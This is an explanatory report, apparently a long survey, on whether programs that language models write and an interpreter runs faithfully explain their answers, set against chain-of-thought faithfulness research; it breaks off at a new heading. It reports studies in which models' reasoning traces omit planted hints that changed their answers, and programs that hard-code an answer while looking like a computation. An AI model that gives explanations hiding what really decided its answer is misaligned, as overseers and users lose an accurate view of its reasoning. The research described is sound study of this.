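# Executed Programs as Explanations of Language Model Answers

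## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Some methods have a language model write a short program for each question, then run the program to get the answer. Researchers who propose these methods often claim that because the program produced the answer, a person who reads the program can see why the answer is what it is. This claim responds to a worry about the more usual kind of explanation, in which the model gives its reasons in prose.

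A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that engineers tune by having it predict the next piece of text across many documents. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chain of thought is step-by-step text that the model writes this way before its answer. In one question from AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, 30 percent of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model must find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. If it first writes that 24 percent of 30 percent is 7.2 percent, it only has to pick the matching option. Lanham, Chen and colleagues found in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that writing out steps raised their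 model's accuracy on AQuA from 28 to 43 percent. Since late 2024, developers have also released reasoning models, which they train with rewards, mostly for right answers, to write long chains of thought before replying. The text such a model writes before its reply is called its reasoning trace.

The steps a model writes before its answer look like a record of how it reached that answer, but they are only sometimes an accurate one. The network computes each token from all the text before it, including the question, through many internal calculations that the text doesn't show. It can use the steps to produce the answer, or compute the answer from the question without using them, and the text looks the same either way. The steps come before the answer, but as Lanham and colleagues put it, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one."

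*Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the model's final answer while it was still writing. On one history question, the probe predicted the right answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended, but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went over each option several times. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the probe at first did little better than a second language model that saw only the text, and both improved together as the chain of thought grew. Training gives no particular reason to expect the chain of thought to be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, since it rewards right answers and the chain of thought only has to be useful for reaching them. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from the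 AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, which can hold much of the working without being a narrative of it.

### Faithful, plausible, correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction." Later work on chains of thought adopted this definition. A plausible explanation convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. In this report, a correct explanation is one whose steps are true and lead to the right answer.

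An explanation can have any of these properties and lack the other two, as the question about the Huhulians illustrates. Suppose a toy model picks option (B) whenever a question has an even number of commas. It picks (B), 24 percent, and gives the comma count as its reason. That explanation is faithful, but the answer is wrong and hardly anyone would believe the reason. A second model picks (B) because a note in the prompt recommended it, but writes that the question itself gives the share with four televisions as 24 percent. A hurried reader might accept this explanation, but the answer is wrong and the explanation omits the note that determined it. A third model has seen the answer key in its training data. It picks 7.2 percent from memory and prints three pages of formal logic that validly derive the figure. Every line is correct, but few readers could follow the derivation, and the model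 didn't use it to choose the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees software's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of how the software reached it, and believes the account. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights never reflected how the system reached its answers.

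Whether an answer is correct is an equally poor guide to whether its explanation is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label nearly 1,200 chains of thought from four models. Of the 790 chains that ended in a right answer, the experts judged 185 unfaithful; of the 393 that ended in a wrong one, they judged 189 faithful. An unfaithful chain is therefore less likely when the answer is right, but still possible. These counts need careful interpretation, because Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The experts relied on surface signs such as skipped steps, so they would have missed a smooth rationalisation.

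Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that strict faithfulness would probably never be achieved. An explanation approximates the computation behind an answer, so it loses information, and it is always possible to find an input on which the two diverge. They asked researchers to report how faithful a method is, and on which tasks and inputs. Doing so requires a way to measure faithfulness without relying on a reader's impression, and two tests from 2023 have shaped most of the work since.

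### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the cue test in 2023. They put a biasing feature into the prompt, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention the bias.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives an exact version of the procedure. The experimenter records the model's answer *y* to a question *x*, then asks again with a cue *h* placed before the question. The cue points to a randomly chosen option other than *y*, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favours (C). Only questions where the model switches to the hinted option are scored. The new chain of thought gets 1 if it mentions *h* and 0 if it does not. Because the cue is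 the only thing that changed, a score of 0 means the chain of thought omits something that changed the answer.

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The reasoning traces that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity was not the cause of the omissions.

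Newer models have since replaced both, and later figures vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Some of the spread between studies probably comes from how they decide whether a trace "acknowledges" a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count found an acknowledgment in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of visible replies, so a user who reads only the reply would usually not see one.

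Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting the hint does not prove a chain unfaithful. Any prose account of a network's computation has to leave things out, so the chain may be incomplete but otherwise accurate. They took chains that had failed the cue test and replaced each with three dots. The answer then changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings, and 60 percent of the time in one, so those chains had influenced some of the answers. They also sampled many chains per question. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one chain in 16 mentioned the professor came close to 0.9 for one small model but stayed below 0.5 for two others. Extra chains made almost no difference for cues in metadata or in visual marks.

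The objection seems right about the parts of a chain that the cue test never examines. But it is less reassuring for the person who asked why the model chose (C), who normally reads one chain, not 16, and that chain omits the factor that changed the answer.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Lanham and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed the steps. This is an intervention, a test that alters one element and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. They cut each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer with most of the chain missing, the missing part did not produce that answer. In a companion experiment, they put a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue from there, and then asked for the answer. In the question about the Huhulians, replacing 24 percent with a false 20 percent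 led the model to 6 percent. No option matched, so it chose 4.67 percent, which showed that changing the steps had changed the answer.

How much the chain mattered depended heavily on the task. It changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of elementary science questions. On the easiest of those sets, the model scored 96 percent with or without the chain. A model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) also changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion on seven of eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies less on its reasoning steps when it can answer directly, which fits what Goodfire later saw on easy and hard questions.

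Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) repeated the truncation test sentence by sentence on three recent reasoning models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. The answer tended to settle in a single jump, on average around the middle of the trace. Much of the text after that read like doubt and rechecking but did not change the answer. The jump often came after 13 to 23 percent of the text in a Gemma 4 model from Google, and after 43 to 68 percent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

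The text before the jump did matter. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition mathematics, the model kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they altered the same share after the jump. The comparison is a little uneven, because the runs with late errors still contained the unaltered early part. The study also dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without a trace, which are the questions where a trace is least needed.

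Both outcomes of a corruption test are hard to interpret. A changed answer may show only that the model copied the last line, since many benchmark chains end by stating the answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested how much that line affects the result. Errors in the final third of a chain lowered the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics by 76 percentage points. When only the closing statement was removed and all the reasoning was kept, the same kind of error lowered accuracy by 4 points. Larger models copy the last line less often, and one with 32 billion parameters followed a false closing line about 1 percent of the time.

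An answer that stays the same after a step is altered is no easier to interpret. Chains repeat information, and according to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), altering a single step seldom matters because the model can recover the answer from the others. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps and invented facts into the traces of nine reasoning models and let each model continue. Most recovered, often after writing "wait" or "let me check". A model that corrects an error in its own trace is clearly reading the trace, but a simple count of unchanged answers would classify it as ignoring its steps.

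Reasoning traces can affect a model's answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), three models included certain expected elements in over 99 percent of their normal replies, and hints planted in the trace lowered that figure by 73 to 92 percentage points. A chain of thought can affect the answer strongly, weakly or not at all, and a reader usually cannot tell which from a single chain.

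### Taking the last step away from the model

A model's written steps can be unfaithful because the same model also writes the answer, with the question still in view, and can always reach that answer without using the steps. Lanham and colleagues give as a key limitation that they cannot independently determine the model's real reasoning, so their tests can only rule out particular failures. A different approach builds the link between steps and answer into the system by passing the steps to a second component that sees nothing else.

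Researchers had earlier split simpler systems, text classifiers, into a selector, which highlights some words, and a predictor, which gives the verdict. Because the predictor receives only the highlighted words, researchers accepted the highlights as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, pointed out that the selector can still make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by highlighting the start of a review for one verdict and the end for the other. They trained another network to predict one such system's verdicts on film reviews from the positions of the highlights alone, and it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This shows that the design did not prevent the predictor from using the pattern, but not that the predictor used it. The result supports the rule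 in their earlier paper that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to test like any other.

For language models, the proposal is to have the model write its steps as a program and let an executor (an interpreter, planner or solver outside the model) derive the answer from them. Lyu and colleagues claimed that this makes the explanation faithful, and named their 2023 method Faithful Chain-of-Thought. Lanham and colleagues agreed that a program used this way directly produces the answer, but said that some of the problems they had found might carry over. In the Huhulian case, the model would write only the multiplication, 0.30 × 0.24, and the interpreter would return 0.072.

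## How a program written by a model produces the answer

Three research teams published versions of the method in the winter of 2022–23. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (for "program-aided language models"), and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, wanted more right answers to questions that involve calculation. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted an explanation that shows how the answer came about. The pipelines are similar enough that one question can illustrate all three.

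Tickets cost 12 pounds each, and an order of ten or more gets 25 percent off. Ana buys 14 tickets and pays with 200 pounds. How much change does she get?

### One question from start to finish

Gao and colleagues give the model a prompt containing a few worked examples and a new question, and the model continues the pattern without being trained for the task. In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, each example has a question, some steps in prose and an answer. Gao and colleagues replace the steps with a program and omit the answer, because the interpreter will supply it.

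The question about Ana goes at the end of this prompt, and the model writes a program for it, token by token. In the style of PAL, it might look like this:

```python
ticket_price = 12
tickets = 14
money = 200
cost = ticket_price * tickets
if tickets >= 10:
    cost = cost * 0.75
answer = money - cost
```

This text does not contain the right answer, 74, or the intermediate values, 168 and 126. A chain of thought would normally contain all three. The model would write that 14 tickets at 12 pounds cost 168 pounds, that a quarter off leaves 126, and that Ana gets 74 back, and it would have to produce each figure itself.

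Next, the Python interpreter runs the program. It multiplies 12 by 14, checks that 14 is at least 10, multiplies 168 by 0.75 and subtracts the result from 200. The interpreter receives only the program, not the question, so if the model had left out the discount, the interpreter would have returned 32. A short script then reads the variable `answer`, which holds 74, and reports it.

In this basic form, the model writes nothing after the program, except on multiple-choice questions. For the AQuA question about the Huhulians, the interpreter returns 0.072, which still has to be matched to the option "7.2 percent". Chen and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both handle this step by calling the model again, giving it the program's output and asking for the closest option. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the program finds that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 am, but the options are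 clock times, so the model has to convert the number to 1:03 pm.

All three teams also tried sampling 40 programs for each question, running them all and taking the most common result. This raised PAL's accuracy on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, from 72.0 to 80.4 percent. A program that produced the most common result is a real computation of the answer, but the system reported that answer because many other programs, possibly with different steps, produced it too.

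### Moving the arithmetic out of the model

Gao and colleagues noticed that models often break a problem into the right steps and then make arithmetic mistakes. Chen and colleagues added that models cannot reliably solve polynomial or differential equations in text, and that they are very inefficient at repetitive calculations. If a model gets each addition right 90 percent of the time, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is below 1 percent. A program can express all 50 additions in a short loop. For equations, the model can declare an unknown, such as an interest rate, write down the equation it must satisfy, and have SymPy, a Python library for algebra, solve it.

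Both teams mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, PAL answered 72.0 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 65.6 percent for a chain of thought from the same model. Program of Thoughts scored 71.6 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for a chain of thought. Across seven datasets, Chen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 68.9 percent for programs and 56.7 percent for prose. The largest gains came on questions about company accounts, where figures often run into the millions. On FinQA, one such dataset, accuracy rose from 40.4 to 64.5 percent.

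To see how much of the difference large numbers explained, Gao and colleagues built a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. The accuracy of chains of thought fell to 23.1 percent, while PAL's fell only to 61.2 percent. In 16 of the 25 cases that the researchers read, the prose reasoning was nearly identical for the easy and hard versions. In one case, a bag costs 3,921,772 dollars and has a 5 percent discount. The model correctly wrote that the buyer pays 95 percent of the price, but then gave an answer about 5,000 dollars too high.

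The test favours PAL slightly, because the researchers produced most of the answer key by putting the new numbers into PAL's own programs. They checked 25 of those programs by hand and found them all correct, so the bias is probably small compared with the 38-point gap.

Better arithmetic explains only part of the advantage of writing programs. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, keeping the prose and letting a calculator correct its equations. That raised Codex's score on GSM8K from 63.1 to 65.4 percent, compared with 71.6 percent with programs. They attributed the shortfall to the rigid way the calculator was attached, which missed many of the errors.

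The way the model writes the program also affects accuracy, even when it makes no difference to the interpreter. Python would run Ana's program equally well if the variables were named `a`, `b` and `c`. But when the example programs in the prompt used single letters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8 to 59.0 percent in Gao and colleagues' experiment and from 71.6 to 60.2 percent in Chen and colleagues'. When the examples put the whole calculation into one expression, such as `200 - 12 * 14 * 0.75`, accuracy fell to 47.8 and 45.8 percent, respectively. The interpreter evaluates such expressions correctly, so the model must have made the additional mistakes while writing them.

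The model seems to use the lines it has already written to work out the next ones, much as it uses a chain of thought. The program is then both a set of instructions for the interpreter and a scratchpad for the model. For instance, part of solving Ana's problem is deciding that the discount applies to the whole order. The model decides this while writing the program, and the interpreter only carries it out.

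Chen and colleagues had a related problem when they gave the model an instruction but no examples. The model sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments, which Python skips, leaving little for the program to compute. To fix this, they made the model slightly less likely to produce the `#` character that begins a comment. With that change, and with GPT-3 in place of Codex, programs scored 57.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 40.5 percent for prose.

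The model also made most of the remaining errors. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on TAT-QA, another financial dataset. In 47 percent of them, the program took a wrong value from the text or table, in 33 percent it had the right values but the wrong calculation, and in 15 percent it had both faults. They judged the other 5 percent to be correct.

### A program meant to be read

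Lyu and colleagues began with a different complaint, that the steps a model writes out may not lead to its answer. In one of their examples, John has 13 Lego sets, sells some of them for 15 dollars each, buys eight video games for 20 dollars each and has 5 dollars left. The question is how many sets he still has. The model's chain of thought works out that 13 sets would bring in 195 dollars and that the games cost 160, adds the 5 dollars to the 195 instead of the 160, and then gives 0 as the answer. The correct answer is 2, but the researchers objected that nothing in the steps leads to 0, so a reader can't tell from them where it came from.

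Their remedy has two stages. In the first, translation, the model turns the question into a program with comments. In the second, problem solving, an executor runs the program to produce the answer. They claim faithfulness only for the second stage and acknowledge that the first remains opaque.

PAL's programs for mathematics contain almost no comments. Those of Lyu and colleagues alternate between comments and code. Each comment poses a smaller question, lists the earlier questions it depends on, and quotes the words in the problem that support it, or else a piece of outside knowledge. The code that answers it comes directly below. Ana's problem in this format would be:

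```python
# 1. How much does one ticket cost? (independent,
#    support: ["Tickets cost 12 pounds each"])
ticket_price = 12
# 2. How many tickets does Ana buy? (independent,
#    support: ["Ana buys 14 tickets"])
tickets = 14
# 3. What is the price before any discount? (depends on 1 and 2)
full_price = ticket_price * tickets
# 4. What is the price after the discount? (depends on 2 and 3,
#    support: ["an order of ten or more gets 25 percent off"])
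cost = full_price * 0.75 if tickets >= 10 else full_price
# 5. Final answer: How much change does she get? (depends on 4,
#    support: ["pays with 200 pounds"])
answer = 200 - cost
```

Python ignores the comments and again computes 74. The comments are for people, including those who cannot read code, though they are also in the model's context when it writes the next line.

Chen and colleagues used only questions about numbers, and Gao and colleagues added simple puzzles about objects and dates. Lyu and colleagues wanted to cover more kinds of question, so they changed the programming language and the executor to suit each kind. They used Python for mathematical word problems, as above.

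For questions that require several facts, the model writes its program in either Python or Datalog. A Datalog program consists of facts and rules, and the interpreter derives what follows from them. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes in a comment that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1. It then restates both densities as Datalog facts and adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the pear is denser than water. The interpreter compares the two numbers and returns no.

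Requests to a kitchen robot go to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a given goal. Suppose a user has spilled a coke and asks the robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with. The model writes only the goal, in a formal planning language: the coke is in the trash and a sponge is with the user. The planner already has a description of the kitchen and of the robot's three actions: finding, picking up and putting down objects. It works out that the robot should find the coke, pick it up, find the trash and put the coke there, then find the sponge, pick it up, find the user and put the sponge there.

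The last kind of question concerns family relations. In a short story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent appears later. The model is asked how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. It records that Vincent is Dorothy's son and Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter, and writes an expression that links the two relations. A small rule engine then looks up what the son of a daughter is and returns "grandson". The rules come from earlier research, so here the executor supplies knowledge as well as calculation.

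### The results in 2023

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets, again with Codex. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model wrote one chain of thought or one program for each question.

| Dataset | Type of question | Executor | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Word problems | Python | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| SVAMP | Word problems | Python | 77.3 | 83.4 |
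| MultiArith | Word problems | Python | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| ASDiv | Word problems | Python | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| AQuA | Algebra, multiple choice | Python | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| Date Understanding | Working out a date | Python | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | Is this sentence plausible? | Python | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| StrategyQA | Yes or no, from general knowledge | Datalog | 72.5 | 63.0 |
| SayCan | Requests to a kitchen robot | Planner | 86.4 | 89.3 |
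| CLUTRR | Family relations | Rule engine | 48.5 | 58.9 |

Programs did better on nine of the ten, but several of the gains are tiny, and the comparison with an ordinary chain of thought can overstate what execution contributed. On Date Understanding, for example, the model reached 76.6 percent without an executor when prompted to split the question into smaller ones and answer them in prose. Much of the programs' 22-point gain over a chain of thought may therefore have come from dividing up the question.

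Programs did worse by 9.5 points on StrategyQA, which contains questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Lyu and colleagues examined 70 questions that the chain of thought had answered correctly and their method had not. In 29 percent, the Datalog program contained a syntax error. In another 24 percent, the model kept generating subquestions without stopping. When the question was whether potatoes are native to Europe, the subquestions moved from the Andes to South America, the Western Hemisphere, the universe and the multiverse, and had reached the "Quindecaverse" by the fortieth.

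They suspected that Codex had seen too little Datalog in training. They also pointed out that the difficulty in StrategyQA often lies in recalling the right facts, which an executor cannot help with. Results from a stronger model fit the second explanation better. In a post on DebugML, a research blog, the same team reported that GPT-4 wrote programs that solved 95.0 percent of GSM8K but only 54.0 percent of StrategyQA, which was lower than Codex's StrategyQA score.

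All these scores are now mainly of historical interest, and by 2023 the advantage of programs over prose on easy arithmetic had begun to shrink. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 97.2 percent on GSM8K when it wrote programs and 92.0 percent when it reasoned in prose, a gap of about 5 points, compared with more than 8 for Codex. On the financial questions in FinQA, GPT-4's gap was still almost 16 points.

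### Taking the executor away

Higher accuracy does not show that running the program mattered, because writing the code might improve the model's reasoning enough for it to produce the answer before the program is run. Lyu and colleagues tested this by removing the executor. They added the answer to the end of each example program in the prompt, so that the model would write a program for the new question and then predict its output.

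Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on Date Understanding and 19.4 on CLUTRR, and rose by 2.9 on SayCan. The last three figures are based on measurements in an earlier version of Lyu and colleagues' paper. The table in the final version gives falls of 23.7 and 18.0 points and a rise of 1.0, so the pattern is the same. Gao and colleagues had found nearly the same drop on GSM8K, where Codex's score fell from 72.0 to 23.2 percent when it had to predict the output of its PAL programs.

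When Codex had to state the result of its program without the interpreter, it got 21.5 percent of GSM8K questions right, compared with 19.6 percent when it had to answer immediately, with no steps. Having a whole program, usually a correct one, hardly helped it state the result. If the model had worked out the answer before or while it wrote the program, it could have copied that answer onto the last line, and in most cases it evidently could not. So for about half of the questions in GSM8K, the right answer seems to have come from running the program and not to have been available to the model beforehand. The claim that the program explains the answer depends on this being true.

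Codex could still solve 63.3 percent of these problems by itself when it reasoned in prose. It probably did better this way than when predicting its program's output because a chain of thought includes intermediate results. A chain of thought about Ana's tickets states the value 168, which the model can then use to find 126. The program only defines `cost` as the price times the number of tickets, so to predict the output, the model has to do the multiplication, the discount and the subtraction all at once, without writing down the results in between. Codex also started on the program straight after reading the question, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that writes a long reasoning trace first.

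The CLUTRR results are consistent with the same interpretation. Without the rule engine, Codex scored 40.9 percent, slightly below the 42.0 percent it scored when answering directly. The test stories need up to ten steps, while those in the prompt need only two or three, and the engine can apply its rules as many times as necessary.

SayCan is different because the goal the model writes already contains most of the plan. Once the model has written that the coke should be in the trash, the actions follow almost automatically: find the coke, pick it up, find the trash, put it down. The dataset is also small, with 103 requests, so a rise of 2.9 points is three more correct plans and a rise of 1.0 is one. It is reasonable to conclude that the planner made no measurable difference. The pipeline was the same as for the other tasks, and the planner produced the final answer, but the model could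 have produced it just as well.

### Code execution in current models

Gao and colleagues ran each program once, at the end, for simplicity, but mentioned that one could also run it piece by piece and feed the results back to the model. Most later systems do this. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) traces today's practice to PAL and Program of Thoughts, and describes it as a loop. In this loop, known as tool-integrated reasoning, the model writes some reasoning and some code, an interpreter runs the code, and the output goes back into the text that the model is continuing. The model can then write more code or give its final answer.

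In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to work this way, with up to eight runs of code per question. In one example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model's first program searches too slowly and hits the 60-second limit. After reading the error message, the model writes a more efficient search, which finds a list of moves. It then writes another program to check the moves, reads in the output that they are correct, and copies them into its answer.

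Commercial models have the loop built in. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Code execution tool* explains that Claude can run Python and other commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, Claude first assesses whether code would help with the request. If it runs any, it receives the results and presents them to the user. Claude might therefore answer Ana's question without running any code. If it does run a program, the program prints 74, and Claude reads that number and writes the sentence that tells her how much change to expect.

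## What running the program guarantees and what it leaves open

In the pipelines of 2022 and 2023, the 74 that Python prints is the answer Ana gets, and no model comes in between. Lyu and colleagues rest their claim of faithfulness on that arrangement. They write *Q* for the question, *C* for the program with its comments and *A* for the answer. With *M* for the model and *E* for the executor, the method comes down to two equations:

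*C* = *M*(*Q*)

*A* = *E*(*C*)

The question can affect the answer only by affecting the program. Once the program is known, the question adds no information about the answer, so P(*A* | *C*, *Q*) = P(*A* | *C*). In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model produces the answer from both the question and the written reasoning, *A* = *M*(*Q*, *C*), so the question can also affect the answer directly.

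Lyu and colleagues point out that if a user corrects a mistake in a chain of thought and asks the model to finish again, the answer may still be wrong, because nothing makes the model follow the corrected steps. But a correction to a program always takes effect. If the discount in Ana's program should have been 20 percent, changing `0.75` to `0.8` makes the interpreter return 65.60.

The guarantee covers only the code, because the interpreter runs nothing else. If a comment in Ana's program put the discount threshold at twenty tickets, Python would still return 74. Lyu and colleagues tried to make comments match the code in programs for word problems. They discarded programs in which a line of code did not use exactly the variables its comment listed. Enforcing all their rules at once lowered accuracy on all five datasets, by up to 5.9 percentage points, and their main method enforces none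 of these rules.

### Four conditions

The equations hold only if an executor outside the model runs the program, the system returns the output unedited, nothing in the program calls a model, and one program decides the answer. Several published systems relax one or more of these conditions, usually to get more correct answers.

*Chain of Code* (2023) describes a system in which Python runs whatever code it can and a language model simulates the rest, updating the variables as it goes. A program can therefore call `is_vegetable("cabbage")` even though nobody has defined that function, which helps with questions that mix arithmetic and general knowledge. But the answer then depends on a judgement the model makes during the run, and the reader sees only the function's name. The same problem arises when a program sends a request to a model over the internet, even if Python executes every line.

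Multiple-choice questions make it harder to meet the condition that the output is returned unedited, because a model has to match the output to an option. In *LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a model translates logic puzzles into formulas for a solver. The solver might return the numbers 1, 2 and 3 for a convertible, a tractor and a minivan, which must then be translated into the statement that the convertible is the oldest. *LOGIC-LM* does this with fixed rules in simple cases and a language model in harder ones. Tool-integrated reasoning departs much further from the condition, because the model writes the whole reply after reading the output and still has the question in its input.

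Majority voting breaks the condition that one program decides. If the system samples 40 programs, the second equation becomes

*A* = the most common value among *E*(*C*₁), …, *E*(*C*₄₀)

Suppose 25 of the 40 programs for Ana's question print 74, and the other 15 miss the discount and print 32. The system reports 74 and can show her any of the 25. If she deletes the program she sees, or changes its discount, the system still reports 74 because 24 others print it. Her program is then like a chain of thought that a researcher can cut short without changing the answer.

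*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this kind of voting for reasoning written in prose and describes it as "marginalizing out" the reasoning paths, which means keeping the answers and ignoring how each path reached them. A faithful explanation of the voted answer would have to include all 40 programs and the vote count. Lyu and colleagues got many of their better scores by voting. With Codex, it raised accuracy from 47.2 to 61.4 percent on AQuA and from 58.9 to 71.9 percent on the family relations in CLUTRR. Voting therefore makes the method more accurate but weakens the claim that it explains its answers.

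When a system has a fallback, some of its answers may not come from a program. Pan and colleagues had the model answer with a chain of thought whenever the solver could not run a formalization. On AR-LSAT, a set of 231 logic questions from the American law school admission test, GPT-4 wrote a formalization the solver could run only 32.6 percent of the time. The whole system answered 43.0 percent of the questions correctly. Since 60 percent of the formalizations that ran gave the right answer, the solver accounts for about 20 of those 43 points, and chain of thought accounts for the rest. The overall score does not separate the two, though the system could easily record which method produced each answer.

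### Two claims that share a word

Pan and colleagues also call their method faithful, but they guarantee faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. Lyu and colleagues attach no such condition, so in their sense of "faithful", a program explains a wrong answer just as well as it explains a right one.

The two accounts differ when the model leaves out Ana's discount and the interpreter returns 32. For Lyu and colleagues, the program is a good explanation of that answer, since anyone who reads it can see that the discount is missing. For Pan and colleagues, the formulation is incorrect, so their guarantee doesn't apply. Their claim is about validity. A solver follows the rules of logic, so its conclusion follows from the premises, and if the premises state the puzzle correctly, the conclusion answers it.

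That condition often fails. In one of their examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote that Dan ranks higher than Eve. A solver can apply that constraint correctly and still give the wrong order. Pan and colleagues let the model revise its formulas after reading the solver's error messages. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written logic problems, this raised the share of GPT-4's formalizations that ran from 79.9 to 85.8 percent, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4 to 79.9 percent. The error messages helped the model fix the formulas' syntax, but they could not reveal that a well-formed formula misstated the problem.

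A program can also be faithful in Lyu and colleagues' sense and give the right answer, yet still contain nonsense. In one example they report, the system was asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. It correctly answered yes, but in an earlier step the model had written that Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan and India.

Neither claim covers how the model gets from the question to the program. Lyu and colleagues concede that this stage is opaque and that the pipeline as a whole is therefore not entirely interpretable. Their university's summary of the project lists the interpretability of translation as the remaining challenge. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs introductory courses on AI, goes further in its explainer, warning that this stage leaves "plenty of room for undetected errors or bad behaviour".

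Lyu and colleagues adopt a definition of faithfulness that refers to the reasoning behind the model's prediction. In their pipeline, though, the model predicts a program, and the executor runs it to produce the answer. The program is therefore guaranteed to be a faithful account of what the executor did, but how much that explains depends on how much of the work the model left to the executor.

### A program that prints 74

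The model could leave it nothing. Asked about Ana's tickets, it could write this:

```python
answer = 74
```

An outside interpreter runs this program, and the system returns the output unedited. No line of the program calls a model, and no other program affects the answer. The question affects the answer only through the program. The guarantee holds in full, but Ana learns nothing about where 74 came from.

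The same trick works for any system that answers questions, whether it reasons in prose, recalls the answer key from its training data, or counts commas like the toy model that always picked (B) for an even number. An engineer can have the system put its answer into a one-line program and have Python run that line. The new system gives exactly the same answers as the old one, and every answer now comes with a program that meets all four conditions. So the guarantee doesn't show whether a system reasons in its programs or reasons somewhere else and uses Python only to print the answer.

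In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) define a hard-coded program as one that prints an answer it does not compute, and conclude that formalization adds no guarantee in that case. They found such programs to be rare among the reasoning models they tested. According to *Once Upon an Input* (2025), however, hard-coded programs made up more than half of what Program of Thoughts prompting produced on a set of algorithmic tasks.

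Many programs fall somewhere in between. If the model writes `answer = 200 - 126`, it has already worked out the price and the discount and left one subtraction to Python. One of the example programs in Gao and colleagues' prompts is similar. The question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program contains only the vegetables, with their quantities, and adds them up to 7. Python does the addition, but whoever writes the program must first separate the vegetables from the other items, which is most of the problem. The guarantee applies equally to this program, to the full calculation for Ana and to `answer = 74`.

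None of this shows that programs usually just restate an answer the model already had. When researchers removed Codex's interpreter, its accuracy on grade-school word problems fell sharply, which suggests that it mostly did not have the answer before the program ran. But that evidence comes from an experiment on one model, and the two equations would hold whatever the result.

### The same problem with highlighted words

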